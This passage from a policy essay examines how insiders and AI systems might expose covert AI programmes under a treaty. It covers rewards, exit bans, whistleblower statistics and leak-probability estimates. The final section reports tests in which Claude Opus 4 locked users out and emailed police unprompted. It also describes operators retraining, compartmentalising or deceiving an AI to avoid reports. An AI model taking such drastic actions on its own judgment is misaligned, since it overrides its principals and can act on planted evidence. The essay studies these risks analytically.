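A reward does little to ease this fear, because the engineer would receive it only once she was safe. Suppose she thinks she has a one in three chance of getting out and having her report confirmed. A $3 million reward is then worth $1 million to her on average, but if she fails she gets nothing, just when her family most needs help. A scheme could insure against that outcome by promising to support her children if the police arrest her. However, the inspectorate would have to get the money to relatives the police were watching, so the scheme might work only for relatives already abroad.

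Governments can also stop the insider herself from leaving, as Chinese and Russian secrecy laws allow. In early 2025 newspapers reported that officials had advised leading Chinese AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States, partly for fear that they would reveal confidential information. The AI company DeepSeek had reportedly taken some employees' passports. The reports did not describe a general ban on leaving. Many Chinese researchers still work or study abroad, but those with the most sensitive knowledge appear to face the tightest limits.

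Exit bans have drawbacks for the state. Researchers who can't travel miss conferences, and others may take jobs elsewhere before they are banned from leaving. A ban may also reveal secret work if a whole team stops travelling at once, though not in wartime, when the government may be keeping everyone at home.

### Killings abroad

On 13 February 2024 a gunman killed Kuzminov in an underground car park in Villajoyosa, on Spain's eastern coast. Russian state television had reported months earlier that the security services had orders to kill him, according to the South China Morning Post's *Russian helicopter pilot who defected to Ukraine shot dead in Spain*. The head of Russia's foreign intelligence service called him a "moral corpse". Novaya Gazeta Europe (2024), citing the Spanish newspaper El País, reported that Spanish intelligence sources had "no doubt" that Moscow was responsible.

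But nobody has proved it. López-Fonseca (2026), in *Maxim Kuzminov, the Russian deserter who failed to keep a low profile*, reports that a judge provisionally closed the case in September 2025 because investigators could not identify the gunman or anyone who had sent him. They had some cartridge cases, a burnt-out car and vague witnesses. This uncertainty may suit whoever ordered the killing, because other Russians who are thinking of defecting can still take it as a warning, while Spain has no suspect to put on trial.

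Supporters of resettlement can fairly point out that Kuzminov gave up some of his protection by leaving Ukraine, which had said he could stay, for a part of Spain where many Russians live. Chang Hsien-yi, by contrast, has lived in the United States since 1988. But people who have lost their country often want their own language, old friends and some control over their lives, and a protection programme that forbids all of these for decades will lose some of its members. It could offer a safer version of what they miss, such as a town where other exiles live under guard. Most defectors don't die as Kuzminov did, but someone deciding whether to report is likely to have heard of the ones who did.

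### Money, motives and invented reports

Payment also makes it easy for the accused government to say that a foreign power bought the witness, which may be true. Operation Moolah drew this kind of criticism from friendly countries. One British peer called the offer "dastardly", and a Catholic newspaper complained of an attempt to buy men's souls with dollars. Because No did not know about the reward, he was a better witness, just as Kolbe's refusal of money had helped to persuade Dulles.

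An inspectorate can't expect insiders to accept poverty on top of the danger of reporting, so it might separate financial support from payment for evidence. It could routinely replace a lost salary and pay for housing, and decide on any further reward only after the case was over. The informant could decline the reward or give it away. These measures wouldn't stop a hostile government from criticizing the informant, but other treaty members would find it easier to defend someone who had received two years' wages than someone who had received a fortune.

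Money may also attract people who have no true information to offer, but such people come forward for other reasons too. Curveball wanted asylum. According to the IAEA Bulletin, Blix complained that other Iraqi defectors were seeking regime change and that the American and British governments had not been sceptical enough of them. Abolishing cash rewards would remove neither motive.

Supporters of rewards reply that the number of false reports doesn't matter if the people checking them are good enough. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* makes this argument and points to the SEC, which received about 24,980 tips in the 2024 financial year and paid 47 people. The team handling these tips is short of staff. Critics put it at 30 to 50 people, which works out at roughly two or three tips per person every working day.

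The argument is strong for financial regulation, where a mistaken tip usually wastes a few hours and the accused company can defend itself in court. It is weaker for a treaty between enemies, because one undetected false report might lead to an air strike. Paying only after confirmation, as Baker and colleagues propose, would help, but in wartime honest insiders could wait years for payment. Asylum can't wait that long, so an inspectorate could offer safety for an honest report immediately and withhold the money until it had checked the facts.

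### When the host loses interest

Defectors are less valuable to a government once they have told it what they know, and they then depend on officials who may have changed jobs and a government with new priorities. In 2005 the US Supreme Court heard the case of a couple who said they had spied for the CIA during the Cold War in return for a promise of lifetime support. They claimed that the agency stopped paying them when the husband found work at a bank and refused to resume payments after he lost the job. The court ruled unanimously that the couple could not sue. It applied a rule it had held since 1876, that nobody can sue over a secret agreement to spy because a trial would reveal the secret.

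That rule protects intelligence services, but it would be a poor basis for a treaty that relies on people risking treason charges. An inspectorate could put its promises in writing and let a small panel, cleared to see secret evidence, settle disputes. Member states could deposit the reward money in a neutral country beforehand, so that no single government could withhold it. No Kum-sok was lucky that the CIA and the Air Force wanted the world to see that America paid its debts. An insider whose report embarrassed everyone, or proved less important than it first seemed, might not have such powerful support.

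## Surveys, case samples and estimates of how often insiders speak

Rewards, asylum and secure channels help a treaty only if enough insiders are willing to use them. Pollsters have asked people whether they would report a violation, researchers have studied people who did report wrongdoing, and a few writers have tried to calculate how long a large group can keep a secret.

### Polls on reporting forbidden weapons

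In 1958 the American Institute of Public Opinion, which ran the Gallup poll, and its partners abroad surveyed people in the United States, Britain, France, West Germany, India and Japan. According to Rotblat, at least half the respondents in each country said they would report secret attempts to make nuclear weapons. Overall, 84% of scientists and engineers were willing to report, compared with 69% of everyone else. Rotblat called scientists and engineers the key group for citizen reporting because they were more willing, and Portnoy thought they were also the most likely to know of a violation.

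But only about 1.5% of the respondents were scientists or engineers, which is about 90 people if the six polls reached 6,000 in total. Sampling error alone would then put the true figure anywhere from roughly 76% to 92%.

The wording of the question is a bigger problem. Respondents had to suppose that "someone" in their country was secretly trying to make forbidden weapons. Portnoy pointed out that nobody knows how many of them thought this might include their own government. A respondent who pictured a criminal gang or a rogue company could say yes out of patriotism. The question also stated that the inspectorate had an office in the respondent's country, and mentioned no penalty for going there. The engineer at the wartime data centre would be reporting her own government to an inspectorate whose office has closed, and she could go to prison for it.

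A similar survey in Norway in 1964 found overwhelming support for inspection by the people and a willingness to take part. But Norway was at peace and had no nuclear weapons programme for anyone to report.

All seven countries were democracies, but Portnoy saw no reason to think Soviet scientists would be less willing, and cited a suggestion that an autocratic system might produce more informants than the West. He also quoted an argument that idealistic researchers would be the most likely to expose a secret project unless the state frightened them or chose them for their fanatical patriotism. A government staffing a covert AI programme can do both, so even a perfect poll of scientists would overstate how willing the government's recruits would be to report the programme.

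People also overestimate how willing they are to report wrongdoing. In an experiment described in *To Defy or Not to Defy* (Bocchiaro, Zimbardo and Van Lange, 2012), a researcher asked students in Amsterdam to help recruit their friends for a study that had supposedly made earlier participants panic. The students could report him anonymously to an ethics committee, at the risk of little more than an awkward conversation. About 65% of other students, who only heard the situation described, predicted that they would report him, but only about 9% of those who faced him did.

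No published survey appears to have asked staff at AI laboratories whether they would report their own government to an international body. A useful survey would name the government, the recipient and the likely prison sentence, and would ask about peace and war separately. It would also have to protect respondents, since those who said yes could lose their security clearance. A standard method is to give half the respondents four harmless statements, and the other half the same four plus "I would report my government's secret AI programme to foreign inspectors". Respondents say only how many statements they agree with. If the first group averages 2.0 and the second 2.3, about 30% agree with the extra statement, but the pollster can't tell who they are.

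### Thirty whistleblowers

Actual reports of wrongdoing are better evidence than people's statements that they would report it. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies*, by Ethan Beri and Mauricio Baker, draws its cases at random from lists of notable whistleblowers from Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, an American organisation that supports whistleblowers. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and come from 15 industries, most often intelligence and energy. Beri and Baker usually spent between 90 minutes and three hours on each case, reading interviews, news reports and academic work.

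| Finding | Share of the 30 cases |
|---|---|
| Had at least a partly moral motive | At least 87% |
| Bore a grudge | At least 33% |
| Had a financial motive | 27% |
| Suffered retaliation | 57–67% |
| Received death threats | 13–23% |
| Sought anonymity | 13% |
| First reported within a year of discovering the wrongdoing | At least 67% |

(The ranges reflect gaps in the record. The lower figure counts every unclear case as a no, and the higher figure counts it as a yes.)

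These figures cover only people who spoke, so they can't show how likely anyone is to speak. Suppose 100 employees know about a fraud, 90 of them think it is wrong, and one of those 90 reports it. A study of whistleblowers would find a moral motive in every case, although 89 people who shared the objection kept quiet. Beri and Baker recognised this problem and collected information about colleagues who had chosen not to report, but didn't publish it as separate data because it was too patchy and imprecise. Their sample also leaves out people whose reports had no effect.

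The bias toward famous cases distorts the figure for anonymity most. Only four of the 30 whistleblowers sought it, and two of them, Chelsea Manning and Reality Winner, were later identified and went to prison. People who report anonymously and are never identified seldom become famous, so the lists probably miss many of them. Beri and Baker attribute much of the low figure to this bias and to the distress that makes it hard for whistleblowers to plan carefully. The low figure doesn't mean that insiders don't want anonymity.

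The use of well-known cases may also inflate the retaliation figure, because an employee whose boss thanks her and fixes the problem rarely makes the news. But 73% of the cases were American, and more than half involved businesses, which can dismiss or harass an employee but can't charge her with treason. The figure is therefore probably too high for ordinary whistleblowers and is weak evidence of what would happen to the engineer.

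The sample is also small. Four cases out of 30 is consistent with a true share anywhere from about 4% to 31%, even before allowing for the bias in the lists.

The first reports look encouragingly fast compared with the fifteen years it took a senior insider to expose Biopreparat, but the delay is counted from when someone discovers the wrongdoing. At least 90% of the whistleblowers in these cases understood its general nature and scope, whereas a technician in a compartmentalised programme might work there for years before discovering any wrongdoing. Even a report within a few months would come too late to stop the engineer's 29-day training run, though it could still lead inspectors to the finished model.

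Whistleblowers tend to move from internal to external reporting, a pattern that deserves more trust because research without the bias towards famous cases has found it too. Half of the 30 first reported to someone inside their organisation, but at least 83% eventually went outside it. This is a problem for a treaty, because an engineer who first complains to her manager has identified herself before she contacts the inspectorate. The inspectorate's staff should ask every informant whom else she has told, and treat anyone who has already complained at work as in immediate danger.

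### How many people would know

Neither the polls nor the 30 cases show how likely a particular programme is to leak. Most estimates of that likelihood start from the number of people involved. Baker and colleagues counted the contributors named in the technical papers on three leading AI models. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 lists 287 people, of whom the company described 85 as core contributors. The corresponding figures are 529 and 222 for Meta's paper on Llama 3, and 1,254 and 712 for Google DeepMind's paper on Gemini.

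These counts are only a rough guide to the size of a covert programme. Each company chose whom to credit, and OpenAI's list leaves out the Microsoft staff who provided its computers. The lists probably also omit most of the people who built, maintained or supplied the data centres. But a company has reasons to be generous with credit, whereas a government hiding a programme would use as few people as it could, and could use methods that others had already published.

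Hiding the hardware takes extra people. Baker and colleagues point out that a state that puts a data centre underwater to avoid satellites may have to hire one of the few companies that know how to do it. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) estimates that 15.7 million of the 20.2 million AI chips produced can be traced to the company that owns them, and that further tracing would leave about a million unaccounted for. That would be enough for 100 sites the size of the engineer's. The paper suggests using whistleblower programmes to help find hidden sites, but adds that the smallest site intelligence agencies could detect is hard to estimate from public information.

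### The chance that at least one person speaks

Suppose *N* people know about a programme for *t* years, and each has the same chance *p* of exposing it in any one year, whatever the others do. The chance that everyone stays silent is (1 − *p*)^(*Nt*), so the chance that at least one person speaks is 1 − (1 − *p*)^(*Nt*).

*p* is hard to estimate. In *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (2016), the physicist David Robert Grimes estimated it from three American scandals. He wanted to show that a faked moon landing or a suppressed cure for cancer would have leaked long ago. For each scandal, he took the number of people who might have known and the number of years before it came out, and assumed that the chance of exposure had reached at least 50% by then.

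His lowest estimate came from the mass surveillance that Edward Snowden revealed at the US National Security Agency (NSA). Based on 30,000 people and six years, he put the yearly chance of a leak at about 4 in a million per person. His highest estimate, based on 500 people and six years, came from unreliable forensic work at the FBI and was 60 times larger.

Biopreparat provides another rough estimate. If it employed 30,000 people for fifteen years, that makes 450,000 person-years before its first known senior defector, a rate of about 2 in a million per person per year.

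Estimates of how often Manhattan Project insiders disclosed secrets can differ by a factor of about 300, depending on what counts as a disclosure. The project employed nearly 129,000 people at its peak, according to AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025). If it had kept that many for three years, they would have worked 387,000 person-years. At least five of them spied for the Soviet Union, which gives about 13 disclosures per million person-years if each spy counts as one. The Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 "Leaks"* (2014) reports that the project led to more than 1,500 leak investigations. Counting each of those as a disclosure gives nearly 3,900 per million person-years.

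The table applies these rates to 500 people who keep a secret for two years. Llama 3 had close to 500 contributors.

| Where the rate comes from | Yearly chance per person, in a million | Chance that at least one of 500 people speaks within two years |
|---|---|---|
| Biopreparat's first known senior defector | 2.2 | 0.2% |
| NSA surveillance (Grimes's lowest rate) | 4.1 | 0.4% |
| Five Manhattan Project spies | 13 | 1.3% |
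| FBI forensic scandal (Grimes's highest rate) | 245 | 22% |
| Manhattan Project leak investigations | 3,900 | 98% |

For a 50% chance, *p* would have to be about 690 in a million, or one person in 1,440 each year. That is about 170 times Grimes's lowest rate and nearly three times his highest. At the lowest rate, the programme would need about 85,000 people to give the inspectorate a 50% chance of hearing from one of them within two years.

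(Grimes's own formula is slightly different. It never allows a group to average more than one exposure a year, however large the group is, but for 500 people the results are almost the same. In a *Correction* (2016), he revised his equations for groups whose size changes, which makes no difference to a constant headcount.)

### Why the estimates differ so much

Much of the difference comes from who and what each estimate counts. Grimes deliberately used the NSA's entire staff, although far fewer people would have known about the surveillance, to give the conspirators the benefit of the doubt. His figure of 4 in a million is therefore a lower bound. If only 300 people had known, the rate would be 100 times higher, and the chance of exposure in the table would rise from 0.4% to about 34%.

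The Biopreparat rate has the same problem, since most of the 30,000 may not have understood that their work broke a treaty. If 1,000 did, the rate rises thirtyfold and the chance of a report becomes about 6%. *N* must therefore count the same kind of people as those used to calculate *p*. Multiplying Grimes's lowest rate by the dozen people who know about the engineer's training run gives an answer that is far too low, because Grimes calculated that rate for employees who mostly did not know the secret.

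What counts as a disclosure also matters. Many of the Manhattan Project leaks were probably careless talk, and Germany and Japan never learned what the project was building. Grimes's rates include accidents as well as deliberate disclosures. A careless remark could still help a treaty inspectorate, but only if someone reported it and an official in another country heard it and understood why it mattered.

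A rate calculated from a single defector is very uncertain even if the headcount is right. Because the count stops at the first defection, luck alone could make the Biopreparat rate too high by a factor of about 40 or too low by a factor of nearly four. Every rate also comes from an exposed secret, which biases it upwards. Grimes accepted that his choice of cases might make his rates too high, but thought his generous headcounts more than offset this.

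The formula also assumes that people decide independently, but colleagues read the same news, fear the same police and talk to each other. Suppose 500 people would on average produce one report in two years. If they decide independently, the chance of at least one report is 63%. Now suppose they speak only if the leadership does something outrageous, such as testing the new system on civilians. If the chance of this is one in five, and they produce five reports on average when it happens, the overall average is still one report, but the chance of at least one falls to about 20%.

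War can give everyone who knows a secret the same reason to keep it. Portnoy quoted a warning that no inspection scheme is likely to work against a population united in deceiving the inspectors. In that case, adding another hundred staff would hardly change the odds that someone talks. A defeat or a change of government could then make many of them willing to talk at once.

None of the people counted in these rates had a treaty to report under, a safe office to visit or a promise of asylum. If a treaty made people 100 times more likely to speak than at Grimes's lowest rate, the chance of a report would rise from 0.4% to about 34%. This might deter a government from cheating, especially if satellites and power meters might also detect it. It is a guess whether a treaty could change behaviour that much. Scher suggests that world leaders should publicly declare that taking part in a covert project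 is a serious offence, even for people acting on orders. This might make some staff realise that they were doing wrong, but others might keep quiet for fear of punishment unless the treaty also promised immunity to those who reported.

A small, fast violation is much harder to catch. If a dozen people know about the engineer's training run, each must have a 5.6% chance of speaking within the 29 days for the inspectorate to have an even chance of hearing about it. The historical rates are all far lower.

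The formula gives only the chance that someone speaks. If one report in three reaches the inspectorate and convinces it, a 34% chance of a report becomes roughly an 11% chance that the inspectorate acts on one. *additional research for plan a*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, acknowledges that the group remains substantially uncertain about covert projects and that its members had different intuitions about them. A single percentage for the chance of a leak is probably too precise.

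### Fewer staff, fewer witnesses

All these headcounts depend on people doing the work. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* warns that AI systems could develop weapons without any human workers who might blow the whistle. Baker and colleagues also expect automation to weaken verification that relies on staff, but they think some people would still lead projects, build and maintain data centres, and oversee the AI systems.

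In 2025 Baker and colleagues noted that AI models were increasingly capable of software engineering and AI research. Even if they did most of the work, a supervisor who read their results would still know what the project was for. But a government that prioritized secrecy might accept worse research to have fewer witnesses.

Automation could also shorten the work, which would make its effect on the formula much larger. In a two-year project with 500 people, one person in 1,440 must be willing to speak each year to give an even chance of a report. With 50 people, the required share rises to one in 145. If AI systems also cut the project to six months, it rises to one in 37.

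The people who remained would also find it harder to hide that they had reported a violation. *Plausible Deniability Guarantees for Whistleblowers* (2026) looks for ways to let a whistleblower deny responsibility because other explanations are possible. If three people supervise an entire training run, there are few other explanations for why inspectors turned up.

*Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), published by the CIA, is more optimistic about the value of human sources. It argues that AI will flood the world with false information and may make electronic communications less secure, so spies who deal with people face to face will become more important. That may be true, but governments could also use AI to predict where intelligence officers will meet their sources, so human witnesses could become easier to catch as well as more valuable.

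Electricians, suppliers and maintenance crews can be witnesses as well as research staff. A large training run needs chips, buildings, cooling and electricity, and people will have to do the physical work of providing them until robots can. These workers can tell an inspectorate that a hidden data centre exists, but usually not what its computers are doing. As automation spreads, the inspectorate should therefore give them more of its private interviews.

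### Could an AI system report its operators?

Baker and colleagues suggest another way to replace the missing witnesses. A treaty could require developers to train AI systems used for engineering work to refuse to help with violations and to try to report them. Such a system would have no family to protect and could not be imprisoned. If it managed the jobs at the engineer's data centre, it could compare the secret training run with the site's declaration within minutes.

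The state could retrain the system to remove this behaviour, or build one that never had it. Baker and colleagues reply that this work would involve more people who might report it. But a handful of trusted specialists might be enough, and they would need to succeed only once. Copies of the same AI system are also likely to behave in much the same way, whereas human engineers decide at least partly independently, so in the leak formula a thousand copies are closer to one witness than to a thousand.

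Operators can also compartmentalise an AI system. They can give each copy a small piece of the work, cut its connection to the outside world, or tell it that the inspectorate has approved the run and recorded this in a confidential annex. The system would be even less able than the engineer to check whether that was true.

AI systems could also raise false alarms. Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 describes tests in which the company gave the model evidence of serious wrongdoing by its users, command-line access and instructions to act boldly. The model often locked users out of systems and emailed journalists and the police. Anthropic warned that this could go wrong if users gave the model misleading information. A hostile intelligence service could plant forged files where an AI system would find them, and the inspectorate would then receive a detailed but false report from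 inside a real data centre.

Requiring AI systems to send messages without their operators' knowledge is also awkward in a treaty that exists partly because people fear losing control of AI. A safer rule would require the system to refuse the forbidden work and record its refusal in a sealed log that inspectors could read on their next visit. This would not need a connection to the outside world, and a person would check the evidence before anyone accused a government. The refusal itself would also help, because the state would have to retrain the system or bring back human engineers.

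Even this would work only at declared sites, where inspectors could compare a digital fingerprint of the installed system with the approved version. In wartime, they might not be able to visit even those sites. At an undeclared site, they could not check which system the state was using and would again have to hope that a person reported it, perhaps the technician who had retrained the system to cooperate.
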